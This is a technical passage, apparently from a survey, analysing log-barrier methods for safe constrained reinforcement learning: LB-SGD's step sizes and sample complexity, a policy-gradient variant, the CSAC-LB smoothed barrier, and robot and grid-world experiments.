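To keep the standard error at a tenth of the slack, the agent needs 3,600 episodes per batch at a slack of 5 and 90,000 at a slack of 1. These batch sizes keep only the relative error constant. To keep the absolute error in the barrier gradient constant, the number of episodes must grow in proportion to 1/s⁴, where s is the slack, so a slack of 1 requires 625 times as many episodes as a slack of 5.

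### A step that uses at most half of the slack

A log barrier protects the policy only if the steps are short enough, so LB-SGD computes a new step size in every iteration. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) states the same condition when it extends the approach to systems that learn from human feedback.

The calculation needs two quantities for each constraint. One is k, the slope of the cost in the direction of the step. The other is M, an upper bound on the curvature of the cost, which limits how quickly k can change. After a step of length x, the cost has risen by at most kx + ½Mx². LB-SGD requires this rise to be no more than half of the slack:

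kx + ½Mx² ≤ s/2.

Solving the quadratic gives x ≤ s/(k + √(k² + Ms)). LB-SGD uses a simpler and stricter rule,

x ≤ s/(2|k| + √(Ms)),

which is sufficient because √(k² + Ms) is never more than |k| + √(Ms). With k = M = 1, the longest permitted step is 0.18 at a slack of 0.5 and 0.022 at a slack of 0.05. If there are several constraints, the strictest one applies.

Because the simplified rule uses an absolute value, it places the same cap on a step straight away from the limit as on a step towards it. At a slack of 0.05 with k = −1, the exact solution would permit a step length of about 2, while the simplified rule permits only 0.022. A policy that has come too close to the limit can therefore only move away slowly.

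Keeping half of the slack also bounds the curvature of the barrier. Standard proofs for gradient ascent assume a single curvature bound for the whole space, which a log barrier does not have, but LB-SGD needs a bound only along the next step. Along that step, the curvature of the barrier objective is at most

M_R + ηM/s′ + ηk′²/s′²,

where M_R bounds the curvature of the return, and s′ and k′ are the slack and the cost slope at some point on the way. Since s′ is at least s/2, this is at most M_R + 2ηM/s + 4ηk′²/s². The slope changes by at most Mx over the step, and the step rule keeps Mx below √(Ms), so k′² is at most (|k| + √(Ms))², which in turn is at most 2k² + 2Ms. Substituting this gives the local smoothness constant

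K = M_R + 10ηM/s + 8ηk²/s².

LB-SGD sets the step size to either 1/K or the longest permitted step divided by the length of the estimated barrier gradient, whichever is smaller. With η = 0.01 and M_R, M and k all equal to 1, reducing the slack from 0.5 to 0.05 raises K from 1.5 to 35 and so lowers 1/K from 0.66 to 0.029.

These bounds are conservative. In the one-parameter example, M_R and M are zero, and K at the barrier optimum is 8/η, eight times the actual curvature. Near the optimum, LB-SGD's step size is therefore η/8, a sixteenth of the largest stable value. Even with perfect measurements, each iteration then removes only an eighth of the remaining error.

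The safety margin that LB-SGD subtracts from the measured slack shortens the steps further. The method also uses an upper confidence bound for |k| and divides the permitted probability of failure among all constraints and iterations. In the illustrative task, suppose the designer accepts a 5 per cent chance of ever breaking the limit in 1,000 iterations. That allows 0.005 per cent per iteration, which requires a margin of 3.9 standard errors under a normal approximation. With 500 episodes the margin is 5.2, which uses up all the slack even if the measured average cost is exactly 20, so the method cannot make a step. With 2,000 episodes the margin is 2.6, and about half of the slack remains usable.

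### Why halving the error can take 128 times the data

For non-convex problems, which include nearly all policy training, Usmanova and colleagues guarantee only an approximately stationary point with accuracy ε. At such a point, the Lagrangian's gradient has length at most ε, and each multiplier times its slack is at most ε. If each multiplier is η/s, where s is the slack, this product always equals η. Setting η = ε therefore satisfies the second condition, and training only has to reduce the length of the barrier gradient to η.

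To count the iterations, they first show that with high probability the slack never falls below a constant times η. When the slack is far enough below η, the effective multiplier η/s outweighs the reward gradient and the next step leads inwards. The proof assumes a starting point with positive slack. It also assumes that from every point near the limits there is a direction that leads away from all nearby limits at once, at a slope of at least ℓ. The constant is

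½·( ℓ / (4L(2m + 1)) )^m

for m constraints. Since ℓ cannot exceed L, the constant is at best 1/24 for one constraint, 1/800 for two and about three billionths for five. With many constraints, the guaranteed distance from the limit is therefore too small to be of much practical use.

With a slack of order η, K is at most of order 1/η, so the permitted step size is of order η. The method stops when the norm of the estimated gradient is at most ¾η. Until then, each step raises the barrier objective by roughly the step size times the squared gradient norm, which is of order η·η² = η³. The objective can rise only by a fixed amount, so the number of iterations is of order 1/η³.

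Each iteration also needs a gradient estimate accurate to about η/4, so that a gradient of length η can be detected. If one measurement of the slack has a standard deviation of σ₁, the average of n measurements has a standard error of σ₁/√n. At a slack of η, this causes an error of about Lσ₁/(η√n) in the barrier gradient. Keeping that error below a fixed fraction of η requires √n to be of order 1/η², so n is of order 1/η⁴. Multiplying n by the number of iterations gives a total of order 1/η⁷, or 1/ε⁷. Under this bound, halving ε multiplies the number of measurements by 2⁷ = 128.

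| Problem | Iterations | Measurements per iteration | Total | Effect of halving ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-convex | 1/ε³ | 1/ε⁴ | 1/ε⁷ | 128 times as many |
| Convex | 1/ε² | 1/ε⁴ | 1/ε⁶ | 64 times as many |
| Strongly convex, with η lowered in stages | 1/ε | 1/ε⁴ | 1/ε⁵ | 32 times as many |

The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. The guarantee is also stronger in the two convex cases, where the final objective is within ε of the best permitted value. A strongly convex problem has curvature bounded away from zero, so each stage can start close to its own optimum.

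For non-convex problems without constraints, Usmanova and colleagues cite a proof that any method using noisy gradients needs at least on the order of 1/ε⁴ measurements in the worst case. LB-SGD, which must also stay safe, needs more by a factor of 1/ε³. They find the same factor for convex problems when they compare LB-SGD with methods given the constraints in advance, which need on the order of 1/ε³ measurements, or 1/ε² with strong convexity. At ε = 0.1, not knowing the constraints multiplies the number of measurements by about a thousand, ignoring constants. However, the rates for LB-SGD are upper bounds, and Usmanova and colleagues knew of no lower bound for safe learning with unknown convex constraints, so a better method or a better proof might reduce this factor.

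The comparison with known constraints concerns learners that can measure only the values of the objective and the constraints, not their gradients. LB-SGD then has to estimate gradients from differences between nearby points, and the totals in the table grow by a further factor of D², where D is the number of parameters. The policy in the paper's reinforcement learning experiment has 588,400 parameters, so D² is about 3.5 × 10¹¹. Training a network of that size this way is infeasible, so the method needs direct gradient estimates.

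In easy problems, LB-SGD needs far less data than in the worst case. In one test, a quadratic objective with linear constraints and measurement noise of 0.001, it used about half as many measurements per step as there were variables, and lowered η by 30 per cent every seven steps. With four variables, it needed clearly fewer measurements than SafeOpt and LineBO, two methods that fit a statistical model to the unknown functions. LB-SGD ran in 0.8 seconds on average, against 213 for a faster variant of SafeOpt and 41 for LineBO. However, the noise in the cost of an episode is much larger than 0.001.

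### Truncated slack and three simulated robots

The estimated slack can still be zero or negative. In their experiments, Usmanova and colleagues therefore replace any estimate below a small positive number a with a, which caps the effective multiplier at η/a. Like the cap in OmniSafe's version of IPO, this prevents infinite and negative multipliers but does not reduce the rest of the noise. In the illustrative task with a = 1 and 20 episodes per batch, about 28 per cent of batches would reach the cap, with a multiplier five times too large. A larger a would reduce the noise but weaken the barrier whenever the true slack is below a.

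Their reinforcement learning experiment trains a policy from first-person images in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot has to reach a goal area and avoid obstacles. They combined LB-SGD with LAMBDA, an algorithm that learns a model of the environment and trains the policy largely on runs simulated with that model. This suits LB-SGD, which needs many samples, because simulated runs are easy to generate. But errors in the model bias the estimates, and more runs cannot correct this bias. They acknowledge that their assumptions about the measurements therefore do not hold.

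LB-SGD also needs a safe policy to start from. In the experiments, this policy came from training on an easier version of the task with a larger goal area before switching to the smaller goal. When kept fixed after the switch, the policy was safe on the harder task but collected less reward than it could have. Training then continued with either LB-SGD or LAMBDA's usual augmented Lagrangian, a Lagrangian method with an additional penalty for violations, on three robots (Point, Car and Doggo) with five random seeds each.

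After the switch, the Lagrangian version's cost quickly rose above the limit with all three robots. Usmanova and colleagues attribute this to the multiplier, which had to adapt to the new task. LB-SGD stayed within the limit, though its final reward was slightly lower. It computes its multiplier from the current slack, so it does not have to relearn one. CPO, which they trained on each task separately, exceeded the limit on every task with every robot, even after 10 million steps for Point and Car and 100 million for Doggo.

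They attribute the lower reward to limited exploration. This is plausible, but the experiment does not rule out two other causes: the barrier's shifted optimum and steps too short to reach it before training ended. A run with a smaller η and another with more iterations would have helped separate the three. The safety result also covers only a single constraint and a starting policy that was already safe.

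### Ni and Kamgarpour's policy-gradient version

Ni and Kamgarpour adapt LB-SGD to CMDPs to obtain their guarantee of a nearly optimal final policy. Their algorithm learns from ordinary runs and does not require a simulator that can start in any chosen state.

In each iteration, LB-SGD collects n runs of H steps and estimates the slack from the average discounted cost. It estimates the gradients with GPOMDP, which credits each reward or cost only to the actions taken up to that moment. Cutting the runs off after H steps adds a bias, but the bias shrinks exponentially with H, so modestly longer runs can make it negligible. Reducing the noise takes more data. To estimate the barrier gradient to within ε, the number of runs must be of order η²/(ε²s⁴), where s is the smallest slack, times 1/(1 − γ)⁶ for discount factor γ. Estimating the slack and gradients also requires a numerical reward and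 cost at every step, a requirement of the standard estimators that *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out.

The guarantee rests on four main assumptions besides smoothness:

- The agent has a known starting policy with positive slack in every constraint.
- Near the limits, some direction leads away from all nearby limits at once, as in the analysis of LB-SGD.
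- The policy stays random enough that its parameters keep a measurable influence on its actions. Formally, the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of its Fisher information matrix (a measure of how strongly the parameters affect the action probabilities) never falls below a positive number μ.
- The policy class can represent the advantages of actions with an error of at most ε_b.

Under the last two assumptions and smoothness, they prove that

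R(best) − R(θ) ≤ mη + (√ε_b/(1 − γ))·(1 + η/s₁ + … + η/sₘ) + (c/μ)·‖∇B(θ)‖,

where R(best) is the return of the best permitted policy and c is a constant. The term mη is the loss that Liu and colleagues derived for IPO, but here it applies to true return and without assuming concavity. The term with ε_b contains the effective multipliers, so limitations of the policy class matter more near the limit. The last term shrinks as training reduces the barrier gradient.

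The assumption about randomness excludes some common policies. Ni and Kamgarpour prove that softmax policies, including those that use a neural network, violate it as they approach determinism, where they almost always choose the same action in a given state. They suggest restricting the parameters to a bounded set, which keeps every action at some minimum probability. This restriction may reduce reward if the best policy is nearly deterministic. Gaussian policies, which are common for continuous actions such as motor torques, satisfy the assumption.

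Like Usmanova and colleagues, they also say that the assumption about directions holds trivially when there is only one constraint. No two limits can conflict in that case, but the assumption still requires that the cost gradient not vanish near the limit. That gradient can become arbitrarily small for a nearly deterministic softmax policy.

With two or more constraints, violating this assumption can greatly increase the number of measurements needed. Ni and Kamgarpour give a two-variable example which, for one choice of exponent, is to maximise −y subject to y³ + x ≥ 0 and y³ − 2x ≥ 0. At the solution (0, 0), the gradients of the two constraints point in exactly opposite directions. The barrier optimum has y = 6η, and the slack in the first constraint is ¾y³, so it shrinks with the cube of η. With η = 0.01, the slack is only 0.00016. By the 1/s⁴ rule, a gradient estimate there takes about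 14 million times as many measurements as at a slack of 0.01. Without the assumption, their general bound on the number of runs per iteration is even worse, growing like e^(4/η).

When all the assumptions hold, LB-SGD needs on the order of 1/ε⁶ samples, ignoring logarithms, to reach a final policy that falls short of the best one by at most about ε plus a term proportional to √ε_b. That is the same rate as for convex problems. C-NPG-PDA, a Lagrangian-type algorithm, needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ samples, but it only guarantees that the constraints hold on average over all the policies of a training run, so one policy may break the limit if others stay far enough below it. Keeping every policy within the limit increases the number of samples by a factor of 1/ε², or 100 at ε = 0.1.

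The full bound for LB-SGD also contains the factor (1 − γ)^(−10 − 12m), which is 10²² for a single constraint (m = 1) and γ = 0.9. The rates describe how the requirement grows as ε shrinks, but a training budget should be based on experiments.

### A grid world with 3,000 runs per update

Ni and Kamgarpour tested their algorithm on a 6 by 6 grid. The agent moves in the direction it chooses with probability 0.9 and otherwise in a random one. Once it reaches the goal cell, it stays there and earns a reward of 1 per step. Each visit to either of two areas incurs a cost of 10, and the expected discounted cost for each area must stay at or below 2, with γ = 0.7. They set η to 0.01.

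Before training, the LB-SGD researchers measured the error of the estimated barrier gradient at various distances from the limit, using between 100 and 3,000 runs per estimate. Accurate estimates took more runs closer to the limit. With too few runs, the estimated step sizes were smaller and varied more, so noise made the algorithm slower as well as less reliable. They chose 3,000 runs per iteration.

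Ni and Kamgarpour then compared LB-SGD with IPO, using the same η and number of runs, and with RPG-PD, a Lagrangian-type algorithm that guarantees a feasible final policy. All three stayed within the limits during training, but IPO and RPG-PD did so only after their step sizes were tuned by hand. With a well-chosen step size, IPO converged faster than LB-SGD and came closer to the best reward. They attribute this to LB-SGD's conservative steps, and their formulas support that explanation. For their softmax policy, the formula bounds the curvature of the return at 2/(1 − 0.7)², or about 22, which would cap LB-SGD's step size at 0.045 even far from the limit, whereas IPO ran with fixed steps of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Ni and Kamgarpour also tried estimating the curvature from the runs, which may have allowed longer steps.

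LB-SGD therefore has little advantage in a simulator, where an engineer can safely try several step sizes, but on a physical machine the slower method may well be worth using.

The comparison with RPG-PD is less clear. After 4,000 iterations, LB-SGD's policy was about 0.02 from the limit and RPG-PD's about 0.5, and Ni and Kamgarpour conclude that LB-SGD is more sample-efficient. But LB-SGD used 3,000 runs per iteration and RPG-PD only 800, for totals of 12 million and 3.2 million. Ni and Kamgarpour also deliberately tightened RPG-PD's limits by 0.1 during training. The theoretical rates, 1/ε⁶ for LB-SGD and 1/ε¹⁴ for RPG-PD, favour LB-SGD, but the experiment would be more convincing with an equal number of runs.

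Estimation errors can still occasionally lead any of the three algorithms to an unsafe policy. When this happens, Ni and Kamgarpour go back to an earlier policy, collect more runs and take a smaller step. This protects later policies but cannot undo the violation.

### How staying within the limit restricts exploration

In a finite CMDP whose policy class can represent every policy, unsafe policies cannot block a cautious learner's way to a better safe policy, though they can in other settings. The expected cost is linear in how often the agent takes each action in each state, so any weighted average of two safe policies' frequencies gives another safe policy. Gradually shifting the weight from one policy to the other therefore gives a safe path between them. A smaller network may be unable to represent the policies along that path, and the ε_b term in the guarantee accounts for the resulting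 loss.

Staying within the cost limit during training restricts exploration. In the grid world, a policy that enters a costly area at the start of a run can do so in at most a fifth of its runs, because a visit has a cost of 10 and the limit is 2. If the route to the goal leads through that area, at least four fifths of the runs provide no information about what lies behind it. But the convergence proof requires the policy to remain random, and a lower μ means slower learning and a larger final error. Random moves sometimes end in the costly areas and use up slack, so the agent can make fewer of them close to the limit.

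Ni and Kamgarpour note that a smaller η lets the agent search closer to the limit, where the slack is hardest to measure, and can lead to a better final policy. When the slack is proportional to η, halving η requires 16 times as many runs per iteration if the error has to shrink along with η, as it does in their proof.

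## A barrier with a capped slope: soft actor-critic with a smoothed log barrier (CSAC-LB)

LB-SGD must start from a safe policy, and it keeps the policy safe by shortening its steps. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Log Barrier Function* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces CSAC-LB (Constrained Soft Actor-Critic with Log Barrier), which does not shorten its steps this way. It can start from any policy and may cross the limit during training, because its barrier still has a gradient beyond the limit. It is designed to produce a policy that performs well and is safe once training ends, rather than to avoid every violation during training.

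The algorithm extends soft actor-critic (SAC). In SAC, one network (the actor) is the policy, and another (the critic) predicts the total discounted reward Q_R that will follow a given action in a given state. The actor learns to choose actions with a high Q_R and earns a bonus for staying random. SAC stores every step in a buffer and reuses it in many updates, whereas IPO needs fresh runs for every batch. CSAC-LB adds a critic that predicts the discounted cost Q_C, and the actor maximises

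E[ Q_R − α·log π(action | state) − P(d − Q_C) ],

where α sets the size of the bonus and P is a barrier penalty.

CSAC-LB computes a separate slack, d − Q_C, for each sampled state and action, whereas IPO computes a single slack from the average cost of a batch. The critic pools data from many runs, so its predictions fluctuate less than an average over 20 episodes, but they can be systematically wrong. The constraint also becomes stricter. If the limit is 2 and the critic predicts a cost of 1 in nine sampled states and 8 in the tenth, the average of 1.7 is within the limit, but CSAC-LB still penalises the tenth state.

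### Why clipping the penalty removes its gradient

Clipping the penalty at a maximum value gives it a value at a slack of zero or less, where the logarithm is undefined, but leaves no gradient to push the policy back within the limit. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a plot of a barrier clipped at 10. With η = 0.5, the penalty −η·log s reaches 10 only at a slack of about two billionths, so in practice the clip applies only to policies at or beyond the limit. These policies all get a penalty of 10, whether they exceed the limit by 0.01 or by 100, so the penalty's gradient is zero and the update follows the reward alone. In the one-parameter example, the slope at θ = 1.01 is +1, so θ keeps rising.

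LB-SGD avoids this problem by using the truncated slack in the multiplier η/s, which stays positive. Truncating the slack inside the logarithm instead and applying automatic differentiation makes the gradient vanish again.

### A straight line beyond the logarithm

CSAC-LB's solution comes from image segmentation. Kervadec, Dolz and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Deep Networks*, proposed a log-barrier extension that follows the logarithm down to a small positive slack and then continues as a straight line:

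P(s) = −η·log s, if s ≥ η²,

P(s) = −s/η − η·log(η²) + η, if s < η².

Kervadec and colleagues write 1/η as t, and Zhang and colleagues write it as μ. In Zhang's notation, the constraint value is x = −s, and the penalty is logarithmic up to x = −1/μ² and linear with slope μ beyond it.

The two pieces have the same value and slope at s = η². The linear piece's value there is −η − η·log(η²) + η, which simplifies to −η·log(η²), the value of the logarithmic piece. The logarithmic piece's slope with respect to cost is η/s, which at this point equals 1/η, the slope of the linear piece.

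Zhang and colleagues use μ = 2, or η = 0.5. The penalty is then logarithmic down to a slack of 0.25, where its value is 0.69 and its slope is 2. Beyond that point it is linear with the same slope, reaching 1.19 at zero slack and 3.19 at a violation of 1. The curvature drops from 1/η³ = 8 to zero where the two pieces meet, so the function is not twice differentiable there, contrary to what Kervadec and colleagues state, though this hardly matters for first-order training.

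The capped slope limits the error that a noisy slack estimate causes in the multiplier, but that error can still be large. In the previous section's illustrative task, the true slack is 5 and the standard error over 20 episodes is 6.7. With η = 0.5, the correct multiplier is 0.1. If the extension used such batch estimates, about 24 per cent of batches would have a measured slack below 0.25 and therefore a multiplier of 2, twenty times the correct value.

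Like the cap in OmniSafe's IPO, this cap fails when the correct multiplier λ exceeds it, which here means λ > 1/η. With μ = 2, this happens in any task where one more unit of cost brings more than two units of reward. OmniSafe users can raise the cap without changing the barrier weight, but in the extension η determines both. A heavier barrier therefore gives up more reward inside the limit and has a weaker slope outside it.

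Kervadec and colleagues deal with this by raising t in stages, as interior-point methods do. Zhang and colleagues keep μ at 2 and leave its adaptation for future work.

The loss bound of mη for m constraints also holds for the extension. The proof requires each multiplier times its slack s to be at most η. This product is exactly η on the logarithmic piece and s/η on the linear piece, where it is below η because s is below η². The reservations about IPO's bound on non-convex problems apply here too, and the bound certifies a solution only if that solution satisfies the constraints.

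### Evidence from image segmentation

For Kervadec and colleagues, the extension's main advantage over a penalty is that its gradient is nonzero even when a constraint is satisfied. Suppose a network satisfies one constraint and violates another that conflicts with it. A penalty has zero gradient for the satisfied constraint, so the next update can violate it, and training may alternate between the two. A barrier's gradient opposes such an update before the satisfied constraint is violated. *Bounding boxes for weakly supervised segmentation* (2020), which uses the same extension, makes the same distinction.

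They tested the extension on networks that learn to outline objects in images from constraints instead of full annotations, and scored the results by the Dice index, which measures overlap and equals 1 for a perfect outline. On prostate scans with several competing constraints derived from bounding boxes, the extension scored 0.813, while a penalty and two Lagrangian methods all scored 0. One of the Lagrangian methods can only increase its multipliers, and one constraint's multiplier averaged 350 million after 200 passes through the data. With only a size constraint and a few labelled dots, the gap was much smaller, with 0.823 for the extension and 0.790 for the better Lagrangian method.

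These results support using the extension when constraints compete. They are weaker evidence for using it with noisy costs, because the size of a predicted outline can be computed exactly from the network's output, whereas an agent has to estimate its expected cost.

### The version in CSAC-LB is flat inside the limit

CSAC-LB does not use the extension unchanged. Zhang and colleagues object that its small gradient inside the limit may lead to a suboptimal policy, which is the usual complaint about a heavy barrier. They therefore replace the slack with

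1 − max(0, Q_C − d).

In the paper's notation, the penalty is ψ(ReLU(x − d) − 1), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. When the predicted cost is within the limit, the logarithm's argument is 1, so the penalty is −η·log 1 = 0. When the predicted cost exceeds the limit by v, the penalty is −η·log(1 − v) until v reaches 1 − η², and linear in v after that. The formula is printed with the plain logarithmic ψ, but ψ must mean the version with the linear extension, since the plain version would again be undefined once v reached 1.

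The table compares the slopes for η = 0.5.

| Predicted cost minus limit | Log barrier clipped at 10 | Log-barrier extension | CSAC-LB |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| −0.25 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Toussaint (2024), in *Log Barrier Method*, defines a barrier as infinite outside the limit and a penalty as zero inside it and rising outside. By these definitions, CSAC-LB uses a penalty. It no longer has the slope inside the limit that Kervadec and colleagues considered the log-barrier extension's main advantage, so it reacts only once the critic predicts a violation.

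The penalty is also weak just beyond the limit, where its slope is η. In the one-parameter example with λ = 1 and η = 0.5, the reward's slope of 1 exceeds the penalty's slope of 0.5, so θ continues past the limit and settles at 1.5, a violation of 0.5 in cost. With the unmodified extension, θ would settle at 0.5, which satisfies the constraint but earns 0.5 less reward than stopping at the limit.

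A designer could correct for this by lowering the limit by 1. The penalty would then match the extension for every slack below 1 and be zero for larger slacks, and θ would settle at 0.5 again. But the 1 is in units of cost, so its importance depends on the task. Subtracting it lowers a limit of 50 by 2 per cent but makes a limit of 0.1 negative.

For large violations, the logarithm makes almost no difference. At a predicted excess of 30, CSAC-LB's penalty is 59.2, and an exact penalty with a slope of 2 gives 60. Near the limit, the two penalties behave differently. With λ = 1, the exact penalty has the correct optimum, but a run with fixed steps jumps back and forth across the limit. CSAC-LB's penalty has a smooth optimum with a curvature of 2, so a run with a step size below 1 converges, although to a policy that violates the constraint. Zhang and colleagues did not compare CSAC-LB with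 a plain linear penalty, which would have shown whether this difference matters in practice.

### Exponential growth and a gap of zero

Zhang and colleagues write that the penalty grows exponentially under strong violations, and that this lets the agent recover faster than a Lagrangian method. But the growth is linear. With μ = 2, the penalty is about 19 at an excess of 10 and about 199 at an excess of 100. CSAC-LB may still recover faster, because its multiplier depends on the current prediction and is therefore 2 in the first update with an excess of 5. At the same excess, a Lagrangian multiplier that starts at zero, with plain gradient steps and a learning rate of 0.0001, rises by 0.0005 per update and needs 2,000 updates to reach 1. If the violation persists, however, the Lagrangian multiplier keeps growing, while CSAC-LB's stays at 2.

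The CSAC-LB paper also states, without giving the proof, that the gap between the optimal value of the constrained problem and the value reached with its objective is bounded by zero. One direction of this bound holds for any penalty that is zero inside the limit. The best permitted policy incurs no penalty, so (leaving aside the bonus for randomness) the policy that maximises the penalised objective must have at least as high a return. But it may get a higher return by breaking the limit, as in the example, where its return is 1.5 and the best permitted return is 1.

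The two optima coincide only if the penalty's slope is at least λ from the limit onwards. This condition therefore depends on the slope at the limit, 1/μ, which is 0.5 here. If λ is between 0.5 and 2, the policy in the example exceeds the limit by 1 − 1/(μλ), and if λ is above 2, the violation is unbounded. Raising μ extends the range of λ in which the violation is bounded but weakens the penalty just past the limit. With λ = 1, raising μ from 2 to 10 moves the point where θ settles from 1.5 to 1.9.

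### The higher of two cost predictions

An algorithm that applies a penalty only when its cost critic predicts a violation depends heavily on that critic's accuracy. If the critic wrongly predicts that a dangerous, high-reward action will keep the cost below the limit, the action goes unpenalized and the actor chooses it more often. Because the critic learns partly from its own predictions for later states, the error can spread to earlier states until enough new data corrects it. Li, Spaan and Kooij (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Cost-Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, identify such underestimation as a cause of violations in algorithms that reuse old data. Lagrangian methods are also highly susceptible to errors in the estimated cost, according to Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

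In the preprint, CSAC-LB has two cost critics but no stated rule for combining them. In the journal version, *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Log Barrier Function* (2025), it takes the maximum of their predictions to counter underestimation. This mirrors standard SAC, which takes the minimum of two reward predictions to counter overestimation.

Taking the maximum of the two cost predictions acts as a safety margin. If both predictions are unbiased, with independent normal errors of standard deviation σ, the higher one exceeds the true cost by 0.56σ on average. With σ = 5 and a limit of 25, the prediction used to train the actor averages 25 when the true cost is about 22. If one unit of cost is worth one unit of reward, this margin lowers reward by about 2.8 units. With a penalty that is flat inside the limit, the margin also offsets the actor's tendency to settle beyond the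 limit.

Two critics trained on the same data tend to make similar errors, and taking the maximum does not correct an error they share. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the margin shrinks to 0.18σ. The margin can also become too large. If the critics' training targets also use the maximum, an excess of 0.1 per step accumulates to nearly 10 at a discount factor of 0.99.

The journal version also describes the barrier's gradient as non-vanishing. This is true everywhere for the extension, but only outside the limit for the preprint's flat version.

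### PointGoal1, where two agents stayed at the start

The preprint compares CSAC-LB with three versions of SAC. The first has no separate constraint and instead subtracts 30 from the reward when a violation occurs. SAC-Lagrangian and WCSAC both learn a multiplier, but WCSAC constrains the average cost over the worst half of outcomes. All four methods used the same network size and a learning rate of 0.0001, with five random seeds per task. These shared settings simplify the comparison but do not guarantee that each method was well tuned.

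In PointGoal1, a Safety Gym task, an agent has to reach a goal area without hitting obstacles, and each step in a collision has a cost of 1. In 3 million training steps, only CSAC-LB and SAC-Lagrangian learned to reach goals, and SAC-Lagrangian's performance later declined. Zhang and colleagues explain that steps without violations were much more common than steps with them, so SAC-Lagrangian's multiplier fell close to zero in many runs and the agent risked ignoring the constraint. CSAC-LB's multiplier is also zero inside the limit, but it becomes positive again as soon as the critic predicts a violation.

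SAC with the fixed penalty and WCSAC had fewer violations than CSAC-LB, but they stayed at their starting positions and earned almost no reward. Neither method uses a barrier, so such extreme caution can occur without one. Early collisions may have led the agents to avoid moving before they had learned to reach goals, which would make this a failure of exploration. The preprint does not state the cost limit, so it is hard to tell how close CSAC-LB came to it.

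### A walking robot that learned to stand still

The second task used a simulated Unitree A1, a four-legged robot. The reward penalised energy use and included a penalty of 800 for a fall. The robot had to keep its speed within 20 per cent of a target of either 0.375 or 0.9 metres per second. The cost at each step was how far its speed was outside this range, in metres per second, plus 10 for a fall. Training lasted 1 million steps.

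| Method | Target of 0.375 m/s | Target of 0.9 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| CSAC-LB | Learned to walk | Learned to gallop |
| SAC with a fixed penalty | Learned a reasonable policy | Accelerated, fell and ended the run |
| SAC-Lagrangian | Kept its starting pose | Kept its starting pose |
| WCSAC | Learned a reasonable policy | Numerical errors stopped some runs at about 20 per cent of training |

The SAC-Lagrangian robot stayed at rest, which used hardly any energy but violated the minimum speed at every step. Zhang and colleagues call this policy conservative and attribute it to the penalty for falling. The robot was cautious about falls, but it violated the minimum speed limit and therefore did not lose reward by staying too far inside it. The agents that stayed put in PointGoal1 are better examples of conservatism without a barrier.

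The size of the fall penalty may explain why SAC succeeded at the lower target speed and failed at the higher one. With a discount factor of 0.99, standing still indefinitely has a total discounted cost of about 30 at the lower speed and 72 at the higher one. Zhang and colleagues list a cost weight of 30 for SAC. If that means SAC subtracted 30 times the cost from the reward at every step, standing still would reduce the return by about 900 at the lower speed and 2,160 at the higher one. An immediate fall, which ends the run, would reduce it by about 1,100 at either speed. Falling would then be better than standing still only at the higher speed, which is where the robot learned to fall.

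CSAC-LB's capped slope may have been an advantage here. With a slope of at most 2, the penalty for standing still is below 144 even at the higher target, far less than the 800 for a fall. The agent therefore had no reason to fall on purpose but some incentive to move. That incentive was evidently enough to outweigh the reward lost to energy use while walking, but it might not have been if energy use had counted ten times as much in the reward.

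These tasks each have only one cost, so they do not test what happens when constraints conflict. Zhang and colleagues also did not vary μ or train a version without the flat region, so the preprint does not show how much of CSAC-LB's success is due to the shape of its penalty.

They also transferred the learned policies to a real A1 without further training. Only CSAC-LB's policy produced normal walking. The fast gait transferred less well because the simulator did not model the rubber feet properly. The robot pushed off with too little force and could not accelerate much by jumping. The transfer is encouraging evidence that the gait is robust, but the preprint gives no number of trials and no measured speeds, so it does not show that the robot kept to its speed limits. SAC-Lagrangian's failure on the real robot is unsurprising, since its policy already stood still in simulation.

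In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Heat Pump Control*, Zhang, Frison and colleagues (2024) later used CSAC-LB to control heat pumps. Heat pumps usually run best close to the comfort limit, where a penalty that is flat inside the limit is most likely to permit small violations. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless report that CSAC-LB maintained the constraints in two scenarios and matched or surpassed model predictive control, which plans ahead with a model of the system.

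## Barriers applied at every time step, and legged robots with many constraints

CSAC-LB computes a separate slack for each state and action from a prediction of all future cost. A barrier can also act directly on the current state. If a robot's knee must not bend beyond a certain angle, the slack at each step is the limit minus the current angle, which a simulator or joint sensor provides without averaging over runs.

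A barrier applied at every time step covers each state the robot visits, not an average over runs. Kushwaha and Biron (2026) point out in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* that many CMDP algorithms constrain only the expected cost, so they do not by themselves guarantee that every run stays inside a safe set.

### Why a fluctuating slack costs more

Let s₁, …, sₙ be the slacks at n steps and s̄ their average. A barrier on the average cost adds η·log s̄ to the objective, and a per-step barrier adds the average of η·log sᵢ. The logarithm is concave, so its curve never rises above its tangent at s̄:

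log sᵢ ≤ log s̄ + (sᵢ − s̄)/s̄.

Averaging both sides over the n steps removes the last term, because the deviations from the average sum to zero. The average of the logarithm is therefore at most the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality), with equality only if every slack is the same. For small fluctuations, the gap is about the variance of the slack divided by 2s̄².

Suppose a joint stays 0.2 radians from its limit for ten steps. In a second run, it stays 0.22 radians away for nine steps and comes within 0.02 on the tenth. The average slack is 0.2 in both runs, so a barrier on the average has the same value in both. The average logarithm of the slack falls from −1.61 in the first run to −1.75 in the second. The barrier's slope changes much more, because the average of 1/sᵢ, which multiplies η in the gradient, rises from 5 to 9.1. The tenth step contributes 5 of the 9.1.

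The steep slope matters only to algorithms that differentiate through the barrier. If the barrier is part of the reward, a policy gradient method multiplies ∇log π by an advantage, so the size of the logarithm matters instead. The logarithm grows so slowly that making the slack ten times smaller adds only 2.3η to the penalty. The per-step slack is also exact, at least in simulation, so unlike IPO, the method does not divide by a noisy estimate.

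### One near-miss in a hundred runs

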